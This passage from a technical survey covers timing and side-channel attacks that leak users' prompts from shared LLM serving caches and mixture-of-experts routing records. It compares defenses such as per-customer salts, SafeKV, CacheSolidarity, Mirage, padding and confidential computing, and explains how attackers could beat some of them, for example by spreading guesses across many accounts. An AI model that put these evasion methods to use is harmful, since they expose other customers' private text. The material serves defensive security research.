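vLLM is software, so the company that runs it decides whether to use salts. Its developers added the option after the timing leak entered a public register of security vulnerabilities in 2025, but an operator who keeps the default settings has no isolation. Sun and Xiao note that vLLM and Fireworks both name timing attacks as the reason for offering isolation.

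A salt protects customers only if the provider can tell them apart, so a gateway that pools its customers would have to pass on a different salt for each.

### Moving the salt to where prompts diverge

A salt in the first block prevents customers from sharing even a public template. A proposal called KVGov instead places the salt where customers' prompts diverge. If 1,000 customers send the same template followed by different personal details, the server can reuse the template for everyone and keep the details separate. An attacker who tested a guess would learn only that someone had used the template.

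Operators already do something similar when they share only their own fixed system prompt. Chu and colleagues compared this practice with other designs on requests that began with the same 8,192 tokens. It gave the shortest delays of the designs that restrict sharing. But someone has to determine where the public part of a prompt ends, which is easy for an operator who wrote the template but harder for a provider that receives millions of unfamiliar prompts.

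The evidence for KVGov's defense comes from a simulation in which 20 ms of random noise stopped a modeled version of PromptPeek, the attack by Wu and colleagues. But when Sun and Xiao added the same amount of noise to recordings from a real server under load, their own attack still had an advantage above 0.98.

### Sharing only text that seems harmless

SafeKV, a system that Chu and colleagues propose, is meant to recover the benefits of sharing by separating sensitive text from the rest. It marks every new block as private and lets other customers reuse it only after it passes a series of checks. First, a set of rules detects patterns such as email addresses and identity numbers. A small language model then checks for private information that doesn't follow a fixed pattern. If the small model's result is uncertain, the main model examines the text together with the recent conversation. These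 checks run in the background, so a slow check delays sharing but not the answer.

A sensitive block becomes shareable only if the checks all miss it. Chu and colleagues write the probability as

$$P_{\text{leak}} = \alpha_1 \cdot \alpha_{2|1} \cdot \alpha_{3|12},$$

where each factor is the share of sensitive blocks that a check misses among those that got past the earlier ones. With invented rates of 60, 5 and 10 percent, the result is 0.3 percent. But the third check sees only the cases in which the second was unsure. If the second check confidently misjudges a block, nothing corrects it, and with these rates the leak could be as high as 3 percent.

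The assumed attacker can open any number of accounts, send requests in any order and time the responses, but has no access to the server. On a collection of prompts containing personal information, SafeKV prevented the attacker from reliably distinguishing hits from misses in more than 94 percent of test periods on average. In longer conversations, the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50 percent when the context determined whether a text was private, though a strong main model raised it above 90 percent.

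SafeKV also monitors shared blocks for signs of an attack. It divides the number of customers who used a block by the number of times they used it. Ten customers who each use a block once give a ratio of 1, while two customers who use it 100 times between them give 0.02. Chu and colleagues give two opposite rules for what is suspicious. The design flags a sudden rise in the ratio for a block that previously had few users, while the security analysis flags a persistently low ratio because an attacker repeats the same request many times. The experiment used the second rule and stopped the simulated attack. An attacker could keep the ratio high by spreading the requests over many accounts, which Chu and colleagues assume attackers can do.

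SafeKV is much faster than separate caches for big models. In conversations with several turns, separate caches increased the time to first token by 50 percent over unrestricted sharing for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, while SafeKV increased it by 12 percent. For DeepSeek-R1, the increases were 118 percent with separate caches and 34 percent with SafeKV. SafeKV also processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches.

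### Stopping reuse once a prompt branches

CacheSolidarity records which customer created each cache entry and detects prompts that begin alike and then diverge, without checking whether the text is private. Suppose Ana sends a support template followed by her name, and Ben sends the same template followed by his. The server reuses the cached template for Ben and flags the last entry the two prompts share. If Carl then sends the template followed by Ana's name, the server reuses the template but recomputes everything after the flagged entry, even though Ana's text is in the cache, so Carl can't tell whether his guess was right.

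*CacheSolidarity* assumes that the attacker is an ordinary customer, or several working together, who can recognize which parts of their own requests were hits. It proves that such an attacker learns nothing about other customers' entries, with two exceptions. It does not protect a secret in the first entry, because no earlier entry exists to flag. It also does not protect a secret if the attacker is the first person to branch off and guesses correctly on the first try. In the example, Carl's guess would have succeeded if he had sent it before Ben's request.

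In four collections of prompts, between 0.01 and 1.35 percent of those with sensitive information had it in the first entry. The simulated attacker's first guess was right for 3.24 percent on average. CacheSolidarity protected 96.1 percent of the prompts overall, compared with 97.0 percent for a version of SafeKV that the researchers rebuilt from its description. The attacker guessed with BERT, a small language model from 2018, so a stronger model might be right the first time more often. The second exception also matters more when someone already has a document and only wants to know whether anyone else has sent it, because that takes only one guess.

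CacheSolidarity kept response times within 5 to 10 percent of those with unrestricted sharing, and its extra checks took 0.007 ms per request. Compared with separate caches, it reused up to 70 percent more of the cache and cut delays by up to 30 percent. Most of these measurements come from a single A100 GPU and workloads with ten users.

To save more time, CacheSolidarity can switch its protection off when the response times for hits and misses overlap so much that an attacker couldn't tell them apart. In a ten-minute test, no attack succeeded when the protection stayed on until the overlap reached about 60 percent. For services that need fast responses, the researchers recommend switching it off at 20 to 40 percent, since a heavy load already hides most hits. Queueing delays barely affect Sun and Xiao's attack, however, which undermines this reasoning. Sun and Xiao also found that the ownership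 flags create a new leak, since a flag depends on what other customers have sent and affects what the server reuses later. Their attack detected this leak with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

### Delaying the answers to suspicious guesses

*Mirage* keeps the cache fully shared and delays answers when someone appears to be guessing. It relies on the fact that recovering an unknown text takes many attempts. If a secret contains $H$ bits of information and each response reveals at most $C$ bits, an attacker who wants to recover it without error needs at least

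$$k \ge \frac{H}{C}$$

guesses. A random six-digit code contains about 20 bits. If each response reveals only whether the guess was a hit, which is at most one bit, the attacker needs at least 20 guesses, and usually more. An ordinary user of the same document has no reason to try so many different continuations at the same point.

Mirage counts these continuations for each customer. The provider decides which prefixes to monitor and can simply choose all of them. In the main configuration, the first new continuation after a monitored prefix gets a normal response. If the customer quickly tries a second one, Mirage begins to delay the responses. It estimates how long a cache miss would take and holds back the first token until then:

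$$\Delta = \max(0, \tau - t), \qquad e_i = a_i + \Delta.$$

Here $t$ is the actual time to first token, $\tau$ is the target, $a_i$ is when token $i$ is ready and $e_i$ is when the user receives it. If a cached response is ready after 120 ms and the target is 300 ms, every token arrives 180 ms after it is ready. The gaps between tokens stay the same, so they don't reveal the delay. About 97 percent of real misses produce their first token within the target time. The other 3 percent take longer, which leaves a small difference between hits and misses.

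The assumed attacker can open accounts, flush the cache and observe the timing of every token in their responses. *Mirage* reports that the system reduced three published attacks almost to random guessing in tests on 500 prompts and three model families. Because the GPU doesn't repeat any work, the server handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as it did with separate caches. Separate caches increased the median delay for harmless requests by about 45 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load.

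However, Mirage keeps a separate count for each verified customer and pools only anonymous users into a single count. An attacker with 20 verified accounts could therefore make 20 guesses before Mirage delayed any of them.

### Where the saved time goes

The proof behind the "provable defense" in Mirage's title concerns the response to a guess. Sun and Xiao argue that to hide a hit, a defense must also make everything the attacker can observe afterward, including the responses to unrelated requests, look the same as it would after a miss.

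Their attack works because a hit lets the server start the next request sooner. In this invented example, the attacker sends a guess with a 1,000-token prefix, immediately followed by an unrelated request. Processing the prefix takes 100 ms, the rest of the guess takes 20 ms, and the second request takes 30 ms.

| | Response to the guess | Response to the unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Cache miss | 120 ms | 150 ms |
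| Cache hit, no defense | 20 ms | 50 ms |
| Cache hit, response delayed | 120 ms | 50 ms |

Delaying the response makes the guess look like a miss, but the second request still finishes 100 ms early. On vLLM and SGLang, Sun and Xiao tested defenses that hide only the hit. By timing other requests, they could recognize hits from a single guess with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99.

This reasoning appears to apply to Mirage, which runs on SGLang and lets the GPU do other work while the gateway holds back the answer. Mirage shuffles the order of responses when an attacker sends several guesses about the same prefix at once, but the attacker's other requests can contain entirely different text, so Mirage would probably not delay them. If so, an attacker could keep testing guesses after Mirage starts delaying the responses, and the limit on informative guesses would no longer hold. Someone who only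 wants to confirm a known text doesn't need this method, because Mirage leaves the first guess unprotected by default. The proof may be correct for the response it describes, but it doesn't cover everything that Mirage's assumed attacker can see.

Adding random delays to every response is expensive. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$ and a hit makes a response arrive $s$ milliseconds sooner, the best possible advantage from one response is

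$$1 - e^{-s/m}.$$

To reduce this to 0.1, the average delay has to be about 9.5 times $s$, or about 650 ms per response for a saving of 68 ms. An attacker who watches several requests has more information, so the delays have to be even longer. In their measurements, Sun and Xiao needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, or 9 to 16 times the time saved.

Sun and Xiao also prove a more general limit. If other people's text speeds up a customer's responses, the customer can use the speedup to learn about that text. If a provider allows an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$, the benefit that a customer gets from text written by $k$ other accounts is at most proportional to $k\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, customers gain nothing from one another's text, and only the provider benefits, because its GPUs do less work.

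A provider could in principle achieve this on a single server by simulating how the server would have scheduled every request without hits across customers, then releasing each response at the simulated time. But the provider can only estimate how long the skipped work would have taken, so on a busy server it has to lengthen every step that might contain a hit. The added delay therefore grows over time, even if there are few hits. The proofs also assume that a step's duration doesn't depend on the text, which isn't true of mixture-of-experts models. The attack still worked on one such model.

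Recovering an unknown text takes many guesses, so a defense that fails against a single guess may still make recovery harder. For customers who need real isolation, Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another. Whoever knows these groups has to tell the provider. With a company's chatbot, for example, the provider sees a single account, and only the company may know which employees are allowed to see the same documents.

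## How can activation records be protected?

An operator can protect records of a model's internal activity by limiting what is recorded and who may read it. Padding packets or separating caches doesn't protect these records. Someone who shares the hardware can still measure the activity directly, and preventing that requires largely different defenses.

### Why operators keep routing records

Some uses of routing records need only totals. During training, a router tends to send most tokens to a handful of experts. According to *RAPTOR* (2026), the standard remedies for this imbalance use routing statistics for a whole batch of text. An operator looking for overloaded experts on a running server needs similar totals, not a record of which experts one customer's prompt activated.

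Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, can require a record of the experts selected for every token. Developers often generate the answers with one program and train the model with another, and small rounding differences between the two can change the router's choices. If the router selects experts 2 and 7 when generating a token but 2 and 5 during training, the training adjusts expert 5, which didn't help produce the token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes recording the original selections and reusing them in training.

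*Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, warns that mismatched routing can make training collapse. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says that reusing the selections matters more for stable reinforcement learning than any other change specific to mixture-of-experts models. But reusing them isn't always necessary, since one of the main training runs in *Miles v0.1* didn't do it.

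The Miles software stores the selections next to the tokens, so anyone who can read the file can already read the text. The selections become a risk if someone later deletes the text but keeps them, or shares them because they look harmless.

Routing records may also help with safety monitoring. In *RouteScan*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose that a provider give an outside auditor the expert loads for each request but not the prompt or the answer. They trained a classifier to recognize harmful prompts from the loads and tested it on collections of prompts that were not in its training data. Across four models and two types of GPU, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 92 to 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

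The test paired every harmful prompt with a harmless version, but harmful requests are probably rare in real traffic, so most alarms could be false. The auditor would then need another way to check them, such as reading the prompts. A provider that stopped keeping loads for each request could still scan the text, but outsiders could no longer use the loads to audit the service without seeing the text.

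### Treating per-token records like the prompt

Nuriyev and Kulp recommend that operators avoid logging or exporting per-token expert selections unless they handle the tokens themselves the same way. Their decoder recovered most of the words in short passages from these selections, so a log of the selections is close to a copy of the text. A company that deletes prompts after 30 days but keeps the selections in a debugging log for a year has effectively kept many of the prompts for a year.

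An operator might try to make traces safe by adding errors. Nuriyev and Kulp tested this by replacing a growing share of the expert selections with random ones and measuring how many tokens the decoder still recovered. The errors made the decoder less accurate, but it still recovered text.

This is plausible because a trace contains a lot of redundant information. The model studied, gpt-oss-20b, makes 96 selections per token. If an operator replaces 10 percent of them, about 86 stay the same. If the operator replaces half, 48 stay the same, while a random trace would match only about 12. An attacker who knows how the operator adds errors can also train a decoder on traces with similar errors.

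The test is also meant to represent imperfect hardware measurements, but its errors are all independent of one another. Real errors may follow a pattern, such as confusing an expert with its neighbor in memory, so the results may not apply exactly to real measurements.

### What totals still reveal

Totals for a single request contain less information than a full trace, but they aren't anonymous. Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct synthetic medical prompts from expert loads. Their reconstructions had little in common with the originals and never contained the correct name, date, age or diagnosis. In a separate check of 54 reconstructions, a language model found no sensitive fact that matched the original.

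The loads did contain a weak signal about whether a prompt concerned cancer. On types of medical scenario absent from its training data, a classifier ranked a prompt about cancer above one that wasn't about 75 percent of the time. About half of the prompts it ranked highest concerned cancer, compared with 31 percent of all the prompts. Classifiers for severe illness and for recent illness did no better than chance on new types of scenario.

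Despite these failures, totals can still reveal information about a prompt. Ding and colleagues used the same kind of record to identify illnesses almost perfectly when prompts followed a known template, and fairly often in free text. Their task was much easier than reconstructing an unknown prompt, because it only required choosing from a list of illnesses. An operator whose customers send standardized forms should therefore protect the totals for each request too.

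Adding up the loads from many customers' requests hides individual requests better. In a total for 1,000 prompts of similar length, each prompt contributes about 0.1 percent. But if the operator publishes a running total after every request, an observer can subtract each total from the next to recover the loads for a single prompt. To prevent this, the operator has to release totals for large groups of requests that don't overlap.

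### What router telemetry reveals about fine-tuning data

In October 2026, Tan and colleagues studied a different privacy risk, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a particular text was used to fine-tune a model. Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller private dataset. The attacker already has the text and the public version of the model from before fine-tuning, and can see the fine-tuned model's output probabilities and router telemetry.

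The attacker fine-tunes copies of the public model on similar texts. Because they know which texts each copy was trained on, they can train a classifier to distinguish those texts from others. The researchers tested this on three models and three kinds of text: scientific papers, computer code and encyclopedia articles. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, using telemetry along with the output probabilities raised the detection rate for training examples by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. For one model trained on scientific papers, the rate rose from 86.9 to 95.3 percent.

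Removing the router's probabilities from the telemetry made little difference. When the telemetry showed only how often the router selected each expert, the gains were 2.8 to 10.4 points. The attack also worked when fine-tuning left the router unchanged, because fine-tuning alters the hidden states and the router's choices reflect those changes.

The researchers then distorted the telemetry for the model trained on scientific papers. The table shows the remaining gain in detection and the correlation between the distorted and original loads, where 1 is a perfect match.

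| Change to the telemetry | Gain in detection | Correlation with original loads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points | 1.00 |
| Moderate noise | 5.6 points | 0.92 |
| Strong noise | 1.6 points | 0.59 |
| Mild rounding | 7.2 points | 0.75 |
| Stronger rounding | 1.2 points | 0.58 |
| Removal of 90 percent of entries | 1.9 points | 0.15 |
| Removal of 99 percent of entries | 0.4 points | 0.05 |

No setting removed most of the leak while keeping the telemetry accurate. This comparison may be too pessimistic for an operator who needs only overall loads, because independent noise largely cancels out over thousands of requests. But an attacker who can submit the same text repeatedly could also average the noise away, unless the operator adds the same noise to that text's records each time.

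The attacker in the study starts with the complete text, so the study doesn't show that telemetry reveals unknown prompts. It also doesn't show that an ordinary prompt can be detected later, because a model doesn't learn from a prompt just by answering it. The result would matter for prompts if a company fine-tuned a model on its customers' conversations, since someone with a copy of a conversation might then be able to find out whether the company had trained on it. The study didn't test whether the same distortions would hide a prompt's topic, which may affect routing more strongly than membership in the training data does.

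### Giving every expert the same amount of work

Restricting access to logs doesn't stop a co-tenant from measuring the hardware. Ding et al. and Nuriyev and Kulp suggest several defenses against this but don't test them. One is to hide which experts received more tokens by balancing the experts' work or adding dummy computation.

The best measured evidence for this idea comes from a model that processes DNA sequences instead of text. In *CipherGenome*, Yang and Liu (2026) consider a laboratory that rents servers to run the experts. The laboratory's own computer runs the rest of the model and encrypts the hidden states before sending them. Without encryption, a server hosting a single expert in the first layer could identify up to 99.8 percent of the DNA tokens it received. Encryption reduced the server's accuracy to about that of always guessing the most common token, but increased the time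 to process 1,024 tokens from 1.33 seconds to 6.85.

The system still has to reveal how many tokens each expert must process. A classifier given only these counts was right 54.9 percent of the time about which of 16 bacteria a sequence came from, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. Yang and Liu therefore added dummy tokens until every expert in a layer had as many tokens as the busiest one.

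Suppose eight experts receive a total of 2,048 tokens and the busiest receives 400. Padding all eight to 400 raises the total to 3,200, which is 1.56 times the original work, and reveals only the number 400 to the servers for that layer. The table shows the measured results. Even without this padding, the system rounded each count up to a multiple of 256.

| Sequence length | Padding | Bacteria identified | Relative work |
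|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | None | 54.9% | 1.00 |
| 1,024 tokens | Up to the busiest expert | 8.9% | 1.38 |
| 1,024 tokens | Independent of the sequence | 6.25% | 2.71 |
| 4,096 tokens | None | 78.8% | 1.00 |
| 4,096 tokens | Up to the busiest expert | 23.3% | 1.22 |

The busiest expert's count still reveals some information, especially for longer sequences. One likely reason is that rounding leaves only four possible values for that count with 1,024 tokens, but 13 with 4,096. When the system rounded to multiples of 16 instead, the classifier identified 25 percent of the 1,024-token sequences despite the padding.

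Full protection would add more computation in a language model with many small experts. DeepSeek-V2 Lite uses six of 64 experts per token, while the model above uses two of eight. To hide which experts process a token during decode, DeepSeek-V2 Lite would have to run all 64. That is almost 11 times the usual expert work and would remove the main advantage of the design.

The experiment also hid counts that the system disclosed, not physical measurements. To protect against a co-tenant, dummy work would have to use memory, threads and power as real work does. *GATEBLEED* reports a related result for a test model with two experts of different depths. Its timing attack always identified the active expert when one had 24 layers and the other had 16 or fewer. The leak weakened as the experts became more alike, but remained significant.

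### Shuffling experts, restricting counters and isolating customers

Another proposal is to run the experts in a random order or periodically renumber them. In the earlier example with four experts, the average loads were 5, 2, 2 and 1 for cardiology and 1, 2, 2 and 5 for contract law. If an observer can't tell which load belongs to which expert, the two topics look identical. But real topics may also differ in how evenly they load the experts, and shuffling wouldn't hide that. An attacker might recognize renumbered experts by how often the model uses them. To defend against attacks that monitor memory, the operator would have to renumber the experts and also move their weights.

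The router could also add random noise to its scores, so that the same text doesn't always activate the same experts. Unlike adding noise to a log, this could make the answers worse, because some tokens would go to less suitable experts.

Restricting access to GPU performance counters is simpler and doesn't change the model. The operator can still let its own administrators use the counters, which matters because *RouteScan* collects its safety data from them. The restriction directly blocks only one of the methods that Ding and colleagues used. They also suggest limiting precise timers and the system functions that let a program move another program's memory pages.

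The table summarizes what researchers have tested.

| Defense | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Equal expert work | Yang and Liu tested it on disclosed counts in a DNA model, not on hardware measurements |
| Dummy computation to hide experts during decode | Proposed without a test |
| Random order or renumbering | Proposed without a test |
| Random noise in routing | Proposed without a test; the noise test above changed only the record |
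| Restricted counters | Blocks attacks that need the counters, but Ding and colleagues did not test what remains |
| Separate GPU instances | Tested, with mixed results |

Separate GPU instances blocked the attack on an agent's instructions, but not the attacks that identified models and estimated text lengths. Giving a customer an entire machine means no other customer shares it, but the customer then pays for capacity that others could have used.

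### What confidential computing hides

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on the network or on a disk, but the server has to decrypt the prompt to process it. Confidential computing is meant to protect data during processing too. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that the hardware isolates a program and its data in a trusted execution environment that the cloud provider's operating system can't read. The customer can use remote attestation to check which code is running there before sending any data.

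Nvidia's H100 extends this protection to the GPU's memory, which holds the model's weights, hidden states and KV cache. If the protection works as intended, a dishonest host can't simply copy the hidden states and reconstruct the prompt. But it doesn't cover data that leave the protected environment. If the protected program writes routing traces to an ordinary log, anyone with access to that log can read them.

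Hiding the data doesn't hide how long the processor takes, which regions of memory it reads or how much power it draws. An observer who can't read an expert's weights may still detect that the model has used them. For example, the delay described in *GATEBLEED* remained visible inside one of Intel's protected environments. Forough and colleagues treat resistance to side channels as a separate security goal and list leakage during token-by-token generation as an open problem.

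Cryptography can hide the choice of expert itself. *SecMoE* (2026) proposes a method that lets a server run only the selected experts without learning which ones they are. Forough and colleagues estimate that such cryptographic methods require 100 to 10,000 times as much computation, which is too much for large interactive models. The slowdown in *CipherGenome* was only about fivefold, but the customer's own computer ran the router and the attention mechanism, the experts' weights were public, and the system did not generate text token by token.
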